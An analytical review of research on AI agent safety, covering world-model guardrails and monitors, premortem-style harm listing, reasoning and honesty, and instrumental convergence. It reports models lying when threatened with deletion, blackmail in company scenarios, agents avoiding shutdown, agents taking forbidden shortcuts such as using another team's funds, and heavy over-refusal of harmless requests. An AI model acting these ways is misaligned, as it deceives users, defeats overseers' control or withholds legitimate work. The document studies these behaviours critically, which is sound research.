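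- With **binding prediction**, a program checks the action before it takes effect. If the world model predicts a violation, the program blocks the action and asks for a new one, which it checks again.

Four models acted as agents, and each also served as its own world model. The two environments were HarnessAudit, which contains digital office work, and IS-Bench, which contains simulated household tasks. Safety adherence is a score from 0 to 100 that falls when an agent uses tools, files or information it should not. Task completion is also a score and gives partial credit. Safe success is the percentage of household runs in which the agent finished the task and the benchmark confirmed it did so safely. Each cell lists the results for no, optional and binding prediction, in that order.

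| Agent | Safety adherence, digital | Task completion, digital | Safe success, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 73.4, 85.1 | 83.6, 84.4, 82.4 | 23.0, 24.2, 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 70.1, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2, 88.2 | 20.4, 20.0, 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 62.5, 74.5 | 85.7, 84.2, 77.3 | 28.3, 28.9, 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 75.1, 78.3 | 89.8, 83.3, 85.2 | 27.5, 22.0, 26.0 |

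Binding prediction raised safety adherence for all four agents on digital tasks, though GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed less of their work. On household tasks, it clearly helped only Gemini, which finished slightly fewer tasks overall but finished far more tasks safely.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model on household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when it had the option. Predictions can't have caused that drop, which may be due to chance or to mentioning the tool in the prompt. Changes of about this size in the household column are therefore weak evidence.

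The drop in Qwen's safety adherence from 76.8 to 73.4 with optional prediction is more convincing. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models making the predictions for Qwen, optional prediction lowered its score by 5.9 and 4.8 points. Binding prediction again raised the score, but by only 2.7 and 3.7 points, compared with 8.3 when Qwen made its own predictions.

One possible reason for the drop is that agents treated a forecast of no risk as permission to act. In one run, an agent drafted a compliance report and queried the world model about filing it. The world model predicted no violation, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. Such cases show how a forecast could lead to harm, but they don't establish how often this happened.

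As with Qian and colleagues' simulator, agents made limited use of the world model. They consulted it in 25 to 47 percent of digital tasks and at most 16 percent of household ones. On digital tasks, they changed their next action after 88 to 95 percent of the consultations the researchers could trace, but the recorded rate of replacing an unsafe action with a safe one was between 0 and 20 percent.

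Binding prediction increased token use roughly sixfold on digital tasks. The average task took about 135,000 tokens with no prediction, 288,000 with optional prediction and 850,000 with binding prediction. On household tasks, binding prediction tripled the number of tokens, from about 45,000 to 141,000.

Agents given no prediction could still anticipate harm in their own reasoning. To avoid a shock, one agent with no world model switched off an electric fan before cleaning it. The experiment therefore measures what a separate prediction adds to whatever foresight the agent already has.

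### Accuracy, recall and distance

A world model can be accurate and still miss most harm, because harmful actions are usually rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 would cause harm. Recall is the share of those 20 that the predictor flags, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. The table shows three hypothetical predictors.

| Predictor | Harmful actions flagged | Safe actions flagged | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
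|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98 | – | 0 |
| Warns rarely | 5 of 20 | 5 of 980 | 98 | 50 | 25 |
| Warns often | 15 of 20 | 45 of 980 | 95 | 25 | 75 |

The predictor that never warns is useless, but it is as accurate as the second predictor and more accurate than the third. The third is probably the best choice if a false alarm takes a minute to check and a missed harm exposes a hundred people's names.

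Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in real predictions. They gave seven models the first part of a recorded run and the next proposed action, then asked whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. The later actions went up to the sixth in digital runs and the third in household runs. Several models' recall dropped sharply beyond the first action, even though their accuracy stayed fairly stable. They also got worse at identifying the right rule, so some of their correct warnings might have led the agent to fix the wrong thing.

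Recall held up comparatively well for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict how agents' environments change, and some models' recall recovered at later steps in household runs. For Qwen3.5-27B on digital tasks, however, recall was lower at every later action than at the first in all four versions of the test. With the full safety rules, this model's forecasts for the sixth action were more accurate when it predicted each intermediate step than when it judged that action directly, but their recall was lower. An evaluator who chose between the two methods by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that missed more harm.

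The test may understate how useful the longer forecasts are. The models had to predict whether a particular action would break a rule, not whether any harm would occur by that step. If a model predicted that the agent would publish the names at the third step, but the agent did so at the fourth, the model would be wrong about both steps even though its warning would have been useful. The models also had to predict what the agent would do next, which is harder than predicting the effects of a known action.

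In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured early warning in a way that avoids the first problem. They trained a guardrail to summarize what might happen next and then judge whether the run was safe, and limited how much of each run it was given. With no guardrail, harmful outcomes occurred in an average of 43 percent of cases across three benchmarks. The rate was 28 percent when the guardrail had only the first quarter of a run, 18 percent with half, 12 percent with three quarters and 7 percent with the whole run. Even early forecasts seem to have some value. But a guardrail given less of a run has less evidence and must also predict further ahead, so these figures do not isolate the effect of distance.

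A world model can also predict most of the future correctly and still miss the harm. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that arbitrarily small errors in a world model can reverse which of two actions looks better, and that a model can be wrong about every next state and still assign the correct value to every course of action. In the publishing example, a world model that got the report's layout, title and readership wrong but predicted the column of names would be a better guardrail than one that predicted those details perfectly but missed the column.

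### Replacing and inverting the predictions

Zhao and colleagues altered predictions in the binding setting to test whether agents used the content of the predictions. In that setting, a prediction's yes-or-no judgment determines whether the program blocks the action, and the agent learns from the explanation what to fix.

In one test, the researchers kept the judgment but replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, such as a statement that the workspace contains several folders. In another, they inverted the whole prediction, so the program blocked actions the world model had labeled safe and allowed those it had labeled harmful. In a third, they replaced the prediction with the actual result of running the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B on digital tasks.

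| Feedback | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal binding prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation, same judgment | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result from the sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The safety gain was larger with irrelevant explanations than with relevant ones. The predictions may still have been necessary, because the original judgments still determined which actions the program blocked. The program would still have stopped an agent that tried to publish the names, but without telling it why. Relevant explanations apparently helped the agent find an acceptable alternative, since task completion fell by 10.5 points without them. GLM showed a similar pattern. For Gemini, irrelevant explanations lowered both safety and task completion, so the content of the explanations seems to have mattered for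 safety as well.

The inverted predictions produced the highest safety score, even though they let through the actions the world model had predicted would cause harm. The likely reason is that most actions are safe. If only the last of a task's ten steps would cause harm, a program that blocks safe actions will probably stop the agent at the first. With inverted predictions, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety but 4.7 for task completion. A safety score therefore means little without a completion score, because an agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing.

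Compared with normal predictions, sandbox feedback raised Gemini's safety adherence from 72.2 to 82.4 and its task completion slightly, but it did not make Qwen or GLM safer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that even reliable predictions do not ensure safety unless agents use them faithfully in later decisions. However, the sandbox shows only an action's immediate effects. Testing Monday's move into the project folder would reveal nothing wrong, so some of the remaining violations may come from harm the sandbox could not show rather than from agents ignoring its feedback.

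An agent can also cause harm by following a prediction that is wrong. In one household run, the program blocked an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip, and the world model's output was to switch the strip off. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch. The world model then rated pouring as acceptable even though the strip was still on, and the run failed its safety check.

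### How much credit foresight deserves

A binding guardrail could use foresight to make an agent safer, either by identifying and blocking harmful actions or by giving explanations that help the agent choose better actions. It could also make the agent safer without foresight, by interrupting it so often that it does less.

An evaluator could measure the effect of interruption by adding a guardrail that blocks the same share of actions at random. If random blocking raised the safety score as much as the predictions did, foresight would not explain the gain. The comparison should also give the agent the same number of attempts in each condition, as *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends for alarms that predict failures in coding agents. Otherwise, a guardrail could seem effective only because it gives the agent more chances to reconsider.

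To measure whether the agent uses the explanations, the evaluator could turn off the blocking and alter the forecasts, as in the test with the simulated bus. Suppose the evaluator saves 100 points at which an agent is about to publish a draft containing names, and continues from each point twice. In one continuation, a forecast warns that readers will see the names. In the other, an equally alarming forecast warns about something else, such as a broken link. Faithful use is then

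F = P(removes the names | warning about names) − P(removes the names | warning about the link).

Suppose the agent removes the names in 85 cases after the first warning. If it also removes them in 80 cases after the second, F is 0.05, and almost any warning makes it more careful. If it removes them in only 20 cases after the second, F is 0.65, and the agent is responding to the forecast's content. Zhao and colleagues compared average scores over whole tasks, which cannot distinguish these two agents.

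Xiong and colleagues provide some evidence that the content of a forecast can matter. The average rate of harmful outcomes under their guardrail was 7.2 percent with its written forecasts, 12.3 percent without them, and 5.2 percent when a summary of what actually happened next replaced them. The increase without forecasts is hard to interpret, since a guardrail trained to read them may do badly simply because their absence is unfamiliar. The decrease is better evidence, because only the content of the forecast changed. But this guardrail had learned to write forecasts that would improve its own judgments, unlike the agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which had no such training.

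Even a guardrail that predicts well and gets the agent's attention can do more damage than it prevents. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied a monitor that predicts when an agent will fail its task and then undoes its last action or adds a warning. The monitor distinguished failures from successes very well (AUROC 0.94), but it lowered one agent's success rate on a set of questions by about 26 percentage points. If p is the share of runs that would fail without the monitor, r the share of those it rescues, and d the share of good runs it ruins, the success rate changes by

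p × r − (1 − p) × d.

In a pilot on household tasks, another agent failed 89 percent of the time, and the monitor turned 12 percent of the failures into successes and 56 percent of the successes into failures. The formula gives a gain in success rate of about 4.5 percentage points. With the same r and d, the success rate of an agent that failed only 40 percent of the time would drop by about 29 points.

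Harm is usually much rarer than failure, so the same calculation sets a stricter limit for a safety guardrail. Suppose 2 percent of runs would cause harm and the guardrail prevents it in three quarters of them. If a harmful run were only as bad as an unfinished task, the guardrail could ruin at most 1.5 percent of the safe runs before it did more damage than good. If a harmful run were as bad as 50 unfinished tasks, the limit would rise to 77 percent.

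## Imagining failure before answering

A guardrail checks for harm on an agent's behalf, but people and models can also check for it themselves before committing to anything. People rarely think about possible problems unprompted, as Buehler and colleagues found when students thought aloud about an assignment.

### The premortem

A premortem gets a team to think about such problems. The leader announces that the project has failed, and each member privately writes down possible reasons. The members then take turns reading their reasons aloud, and the project manager uses them to strengthen the plan. For the staff survey, the leader might say that it is now next month and the respondents' names have leaked, then ask how it happened. Explaining a future event as if it had already happened is called prospective hindsight.

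The psychologist Gary Klein brought the premortem to a wide audience in 2007 with *Performing a Project Premortem* in Harvard Business Review, but the article overstates a finding it cites. It says that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that prospective hindsight makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons than people who considered that it might happen, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons, so the extra ones may have been bad.

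Later studies tested the premortem itself. Collins describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its drawbacks did. In a 2016 experiment, 101 experienced managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, used either a premortem or brainstorming to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel that did not know which method each team had used judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. This is better evidence of quality than the 1989 study offers, but it comes from only about 20 teams and one plan.

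It is less clear that people act on the problems they find. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams on a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure. They often said the game was too complex, but few simplified their designs. Gandhi (2021) compared premortems with other exercises, such as imagining success, in three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. The premortem reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame a bad result on things outside their control, such as luck. People who did a premortem were no more likely than the others to act to improve their results.

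Imagining a good deed may have a similar limit. In 2014, Brendan Gaesser and Daniel Schacter reported three experiments in which people read about someone in trouble. Those who imagined helping that person, or remembered helping someone in the past, reported greater willingness to help than people in the control conditions. But saying so takes no effort, so these results do not show how many would have helped.

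### Listing harms before answering

*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has language models do something like a premortem. Before answering, the model lists ways its answer could cause harm, explains the consequences of each, and sets constraints to prevent them. It then writes an answer that follows those constraints.

Kim and colleagues call this premortem reasoning, but they prompt the model to consider how an answer *could* cause harm. In a premortem, people assume that the harm has already happened, and that assumption produced the extra reasons in the 1989 study. InvThink is closer to what that study's comparison group did.

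The researchers tested three versions. The first only adds the instructions to the prompt. The second fine-tunes a model on about 30,000 conversations for which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the analysis of harms. The third adds reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the highest risk score that a moderation program gives the final answer. The reward does not depend on whether the model predicted the harms correctly.

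One test, TRIDENT, has 2,652 requests for unethical help in law, medicine and finance, and three LLM judges rate each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Another test uses scenarios from Anthropic in which a model working as a company's agent faces a threat to its autonomy or a conflict of goals, and can respond with harmful actions such as blackmail. The table shows the average results for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

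| Method | Harmfulness of answers (1–5) | Harmful actions in company scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 3.22 | 6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 3.21 | 7 |
| Safety instruction | 2.62 | 4 |
| InvThink prompt | 2.19 | 2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.18 | 4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.89 | 2 |
| InvThink fine-tuning | 1.84 | 1 |
| InvThink fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.57 | 0 |

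The paper's headline result is a 32 percent reduction in harmfulness, from 3.22 with no special prompt to 2.19 with the InvThink prompt. Compared with a simple safety instruction, the reduction is 16 percent, and ordinary fine-tuning did as well as the InvThink prompt. The fairest comparison is between the two fully trained versions, where InvThink lowered harmfulness from 1.89 to 1.57, or about 17 percent. That reduction may partly come from knowledge the models learned from Gemini, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated this from the effect of listing harms.

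The three small models rarely took harmful actions in the company scenarios even without the prompt, so they had little room to improve. Across a wider set of 26 models, the prompt reduced blackmail by an average of 90 percent and simulated attempts at murder by 44 percent. Gemini models had the most room to improve, with harmful actions in 27 percent of cases on average, compared with under 5 percent for GPT and Claude models. On TRIDENT, however, OpenAI's larger 2025 models scored about the same whether they received the InvThink prompt, a safety instruction or a request to reason step by step.

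Step-by-step reasoning did not make the small models safer, which suggests that they needed to reason about harm in particular. But the InvThink prompt also includes a warning that the request might be dangerous, which alone could make a model more cautious. The prompt also leads the model to write more, and the tested methods that used more tokens tended to be safer.

Kim and colleagues ran a control that addresses both points. They rewrote 23,063 training examples so that the analysis listed positive goals instead of harms, keeping the prompts, structure and total length the same. They then trained one copy of Qwen-2.5-7B on each set. The copy that listed goals was just as safe as the copy that listed harms, with slightly lower average harmfulness (1.01 compared with 1.23).

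This control cannot show whether listing harms helps a model that still answers questions, because both copies also refused 98 percent of harmless requests. The training data for this experiment contained only refusals, so both had learned to refuse nearly everything, and a model that always refuses is safe whatever it writes first. Excessive refusal also affects the main results. The fully trained Qwen-3-8B refused 36 percent of harmless requests, and adding a penalty for needless refusals lowered this only to 32 percent.

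### Simulating what happens if people follow the advice

InvThink usually lists two or three harms per request. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look further ahead, at what might happen over months or years if people acted on a model's advice. After the model drafts an answer, a simulator (GPT-4o-mini) generates events that could follow, then events that could follow from those. It labels each event's likelihood, severity and time scale. It then picks groups of people the most important events would affect, such as small business owners, and writes feedback from their point of view. The original model uses this feedback to revise its answer.

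GPT-4o judged which of two answers was better on 100 prompts from each of three safety benchmarks. The table shows how often the revised answers won and lost against the strongest competing method, in which several copies of a model debate the answer. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model giving the advice | AdvBench, won and lost (%) | SafeRLHF, won and lost (%) | WildGuardMix, won and lost (%) |
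|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, "uncensored" version | 92, 2 | 76, 14 | 54, 25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99, 0 | 61, 18 | 50, 39 |

The advantage was largest on AdvBench, which consists mostly of short, openly harmful requests. A model can recognize those without foreseeing events years away. On WildGuardMix, which includes some requests hidden inside long stories, GPT-4o-mini's lead of 50 to 39 could easily be due to chance.

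These results involved no training. Sun and colleagues also trained a model on revised answers to 12,000 prompts so that it could give such answers without running the simulator. This model did better than models trained with two competing methods, but 61 percent of its comparisons with one of them on AdvBench were ties.

To test for delayed harm specifically, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 3.5 generate prompts that look harmless but could lead to harm if someone followed the advice. Human annotators checked them, and the final set had 100. The researchers' method was over 20 percent better than the alternatives at identifying these prompts. However, an LLM had also drafted possible long-term consequences for each prompt, and the annotators used those drafts to choose the correct label. The test may therefore favor a method that generates consequences similarly.

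The larger problem is that one OpenAI model predicted the consequences and a closely related one judged the answers. If both make the same errors about how societies work, the judge will reward answers based on those errors. The researchers compared one simulation with real events. They described, without names or dates, a plan like Volkswagen's to make cars detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. The simulator predicted an investigation and a public outcry, and the revised answer advised against the plan. But the scandal broke in 2015 and was widely reported, so GPT-4o-mini's prediction may have come from reports in its training data. A better test would use decisions made after the simulator's training ended and check its predictions as events unfolded.

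A correct prediction also did not guarantee a better answer. In one case, a user asked how long a cousin should wait in the car during a robbery. The simulator identified the groups of people who would suffer. The revised answer urged the user to reconsider but still gave advice on the timing.

### Reasoning and honesty

Reasoning may change a model's choice even if nobody tells it to consider harm. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the employee a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model recommended the honest or the deceptive option, either immediately or after writing up to 64 sentences of reasoning.

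Without reasoning, models favored honesty in about 80 percent of cases. Reasoning made them more honest in all the model families tested (Gemma, Qwen, Olmo and Gemini), and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect, though not for Gemini 3 Flash. Reasoning seems to have the opposite effect on people. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more honest under time pressure.

The paper tested whether reasoning helps a model find good arguments for honesty, and concluded that the text of the reasoning cannot fully explain the model's decision. The researchers cut off Gemma-3-27B's reasoning just before it revealed a decision and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the choice. Gemini was right for about 97 percent of the traces that led to honest recommendations but only 53 percent of those that led to deceptive ones. The paper describes the second figure as no better than chance.

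The traces are more informative than that description suggests. With 100 traces of each kind, the rater would have predicted deception for 53 of the deceptive traces and 3 of the honest ones, so about 95 percent of those predictions would have been correct. A rater that used no information from the text would have predicted deception equally often for both kinds. The rater apparently predicted honesty unless the text clearly indicated deception, and about half of the deceptive traces did not. In a looser test, in which some traces may have revealed the decision, raters identified 70 to 81 percent of the deceptive choices.

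Yuan and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the geometry of the model's activations. They propose that honest answers occupy a broad, stable region and deceptive answers occupy small, unstable ones. Because reasoning shifts the activations, the model is more likely to leave a deceptive region than an honest one. They found that deceptive recommendations changed more often than honest ones when they reworded the dilemma, generated the reasoning again or added random noise to the activations during reasoning.

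Some of this difference would appear without any special geometry. Suppose a model recommends honesty 80 percent of the time on every dilemma. If it answers again, a deceptive recommendation will change 80 percent of the time and an honest one 20 percent of the time, because honesty is more common.

A different test avoids this problem. The researchers took pairs of activations that led to the same answer and moved gradually from one to the other, checking whether the answer stayed likely along the way. In Gemma-3-12B, the answer stayed likely for all 192 honest pairs but only 161 of 192 deceptive ones. In Olmo-3-7B, it stayed likely for all of the honest pairs and about half of the deceptive ones. But in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen-3-4B, it stayed likely for every pair, and a difference between honest and deceptive pairs appeared only after the researchers added noise. The geometric account therefore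 fits some models much better than others.

Reasoning can also accompany deliberate lies. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) studied QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. When told in a prompt that it would be deleted for telling the truth, the model gave false answers to at least 60 percent of factual questions in every category. In published examples from this and other tests, its reasoning acknowledged the truth and then justified hiding it. A detector based on the model's activations identified deception with 89 percent accuracy.

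These findings do not contradict those of Yuan and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues did not test whether QwQ would have lied less without reasoning. The prompts also differed. The threat described the consequences of honesty and said that lying would keep the model running. The model could have interpreted this as an instruction to lie. In another of their experiments, it explicitly reasoned that the user wanted it to lie.

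Both studies nevertheless suggest that thinking about consequences can make a model less honest. In the first study, models became less honest as the disadvantages of honesty grew. The effect of imagining consequences may therefore depend on whether those consequences are the harm a lie would do to others or the disadvantages of telling the truth.

### Equal amounts of reasoning

None of these studies shows that imagining consequences makes a model safer than the same amount of other reasoning would, without making it refuse ordinary requests. An evaluator could test this by giving a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests under four conditions. In the first, the model answers immediately. In the other three, it first writes about 300 words on the wording and layout of its answer, on the benefits of answering, or on the harm that could follow. Every prompt should carry the same safety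 warning, so that those three conditions differ only in the topic of the reasoning. The results in the table are invented.

| What the model writes first | Harmful answers, out of 100 harmful requests | Refusals, out of 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 5 |
| Wording and layout | 28 | 6 |
| Benefits of answering | 27 | 5 |
| Possible harm | 12 | 8 |

Here, writing about harm prevents 28 harmful answers. Writing about the layout prevents 12, so 12 of the 28 are due to reasoning in general and the other 16 to thinking about harm. If the last row had 60 refusals instead of 8, the model would mostly have become more reluctant to answer anything.

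The evaluator could also replace the model's list of harms with an equally long list written for a different request, much as Zhao and colleagues did with their world models' explanations. If the model's answers stayed just as safe, it was not using the particular harms it had listed. A fifth condition could test the premortem's distinctive feature by telling the model that its answer has already caused harm and asking it to explain how.

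For dilemmas about honesty, the evaluator should vary whose future the model imagines. Some prompts could request 300 words on how a lie would affect the person who believed it, and others 300 words on how telling the truth would harm the speaker. If the first group made the model more honest and the second made it less honest, the content of its reasoning would be affecting its choice. If both made it more honest by the same amount, that would support Yuan and colleagues' view that reasoning has an effect apart from its content.

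## Rule-breaking shortcuts that serve a goal

Models recommended lying more often when telling the truth had worse consequences, so thinking about consequences does not always improve behavior. An agent that plans further ahead may find more harms to avoid, but it may also find more ways that breaking a rule would help it finish its task.

### The instrumental convergence argument

An agent booking a trip to Lisbon and an agent publishing a staff survey have different goals, but each will fail if someone switches it off halfway through or if it runs out of computing budget. An agent that foresees this has a reason to keep running and to gather resources, whatever its goal is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely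 to pursue them. In a passage that *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes, Bostrom adds that even agents that do not value survival for its own sake would often value it as a means to their goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, staying in operation would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal.
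2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to try to stay in operation.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid being shut down.

Thorstad objects to the move from the first step, about what would help an agent reach one goal, to the second, about what the agent will do, because an agent may have several goals that conflict. His companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

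The argument needs a further premise about how much weight agents give to rules and to other people, which foresight does not supply. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 points to an agent, and a forbidden shortcut would raise its chance of finishing from 20 to 90 percent. The shortcut is then worth 70 points on average. An agent that counts breaking the rule as a loss of 30 points takes the shortcut, and one that counts it as a loss of 80 does not, even though both foresee the same consequences.

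Foresight can even give an agent a reason to accept shutdown. Thorstad points out that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would have bad results. An agent that cares about those results should revise its predictions and may then prefer to stop. This argument holds only if the agent cares, which depends on how developers trained it.

Other philosophers accept a weaker version of the thesis. According to *The Veto Variable*, Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires would bias agents toward certain choices without guaranteeing them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute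 power.

Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. Showing that some agents will break some rules to finish ordinary work requires much less evidence, and researchers can test for this directly.

### Seven office tasks with a shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic office tasks: validate an accounts report, cover a shortfall in a cloud-computing budget, submit a computing job before a deadline, continue a software rollout during maintenance, save a training run before a cost-control shutdown, submit an analysis before a machine was retired, and hand over support work to the next shift.

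Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as using another team's funds or overriding a shutdown control. The prompt did not mention the shortcut, so the agent had to find it among the files and tools. A program then checked the agent's actions without relying on its reasoning. Some of the shortcuts, such as resisting shutdown, are standard examples of instrumental behavior, and the researchers included others for comparison.

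Each model attempted every task three times in each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The table shows how often agents took the shortcut. Some counts are calculated from the published differences between conditions.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline (shortcut forbidden but useful, approved route open) | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 |
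| Baseline, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Baseline, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden but useful, approved route blocked | 37 |

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Eighteen of those runs did not involve rule-breaking, because they came from the two conditions that permitted the shortcut. In the other six conditions, agents broke the rule in 5.4 percent of runs.

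Few of the models took the shortcut at close to the average rate. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro together took it in about 17 percent of their runs and produced 66.3 percent of the cases. The other eight models took it in 2.2 percent of their runs, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. The gap between the Gemini models and the rest was 14.8 percentage points, but its size is uncertain (95 percent interval, about 5 to 27) because there were only seven tasks, three of which accounted for 85 percent of the cases.

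Blocking the approved route had the largest effect, raising the rate of forbidden shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both cut the cloud services they could and requested more money, but were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Most agents did not take the forbidden shortcut even when they could not succeed without it. Describing success as critical made no difference, so whether agents had an approved route seems to have mattered more than how urgent the task sounded.

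The effect of blocking may not carry over to other jobs, because the blocked tasks also had to give the agent a way around the block. A small follow-up with the two Gemini models suggests that the effect is easy to reduce. On the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. A reminder to report problems instead of breaking policy reduced this to 4 of 18. Stating the specific rule in the prompt had the same result, as did giving the agent an accepted way to report that it was stuck.

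### What the useless shortcut isolates

An agent might take a shortcut because it helps with the task, because the agent has misread the rules, or because the agent tends to try any tool it finds. The two conditions that permitted the shortcut help separate these explanations because they differed mainly in whether the shortcut was useful. Agents took the useful shortcut in 17 runs and the useless one in 1, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. If they had acted out of confusion or curiosity, they should have taken both about equally often.

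This is good evidence that usefulness affects what agents do, but an agent that takes a permitted shortcut breaks no rule. The benchmark has no condition in which the shortcut is forbidden and useless. Adding one would show whether usefulness also explains why agents take forbidden shortcuts.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also had three LLMs review the 86 cases, which confirmed that the shortcut served the task in 83 of them. The other three appear to be scoring errors. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the approved route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that stated the relevant limits before it acted. Ignorance of the rules therefore probably explains few cases, although opening a document does not prove that the agent understood it.

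### Serving a goal without planning ahead

The benchmark doesn't measure or vary how far ahead agents look. An agent that tries the approved route, gets an error and then uses another tool that works may be choosing one step at a time, like the agent that always booked the cheapest flight. An agent that planned its rule-breaking might take another team's funds before it ran short, or weaken a shutdown control long before the shutdown. The tasks were too short to leave much room for such preparation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

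A shutdown experiment that Thorstad discusses shows how an action can look more strategic than it is. Schlatter and colleagues had models solve math problems, then told them that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a later test by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained that they should comply by continuing to request problems. Much of the apparent self-preservation may therefore have come from unclear instructions about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown.

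To test whether foresight makes rule-breaking more likely, an evaluator could let half of the agents simulate actions before taking them. In some tasks, the simulation would show that the approved route is going to fail. If foresight mainly helps agents find useful shortcuts, agents with the simulator should break the rules more often in these tasks than agents without it. In other tasks, the simulation would show that taking the shortcut cuts off another team's service. If foresight also makes agents more considerate, the simulator should reduce rule-breaking in these tasks. Agents that took the shortcut before reaching the point where the approved route fails would provide the clearest evidence of planning.

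### Instrumental answers during training

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that helps a model succeed. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. In its last stage, the model earned rewards for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math and coding problems.

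The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 questions. Each question described a situation and asked what the model would do. In one, the model was organizing a conference that some people might disrupt. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed instrumental behavior, such as deception or avoiding shutdown.

| Stage of training | Instrumental answers (%) |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0 |
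| After learning which answers people prefer | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2 |
| Step 175 | 34.2 |
| Step 200 | 46.1 |
| Step 275 | 38.2 |
| Step 800 | 22.4 |
| Final model | 11.8 |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that such behavior rises early in reinforcement learning and then falls. The evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence for the rise. Most of the increase came during preference training, before reinforcement learning began. The count peaks at step 200, where it is nine answers higher than at step 175. GPT-4o and a second judge also agreed least at step 200, giving the same verdict on only 55 percent of answers.

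Between the first stage and the final model, 13 answers stopped being instrumental and 3 became so, a difference unlikely by chance (p = .02, sign test). In a larger model from the same family, the share of instrumental answers fell from 35.5 to 22.4 percent. There, 17 answers stopped being instrumental and 7 became so, which is weaker evidence (p = .06).

The answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to goals. The researchers cut off each response at 1,024 tokens. If the later copies reasoned longer, more of their responses would have ended before stating a plan, and the judge would have had less to flag. The test also scores what a model writes about an imagined situation, so the final model might still take a shortcut when it has real tools.

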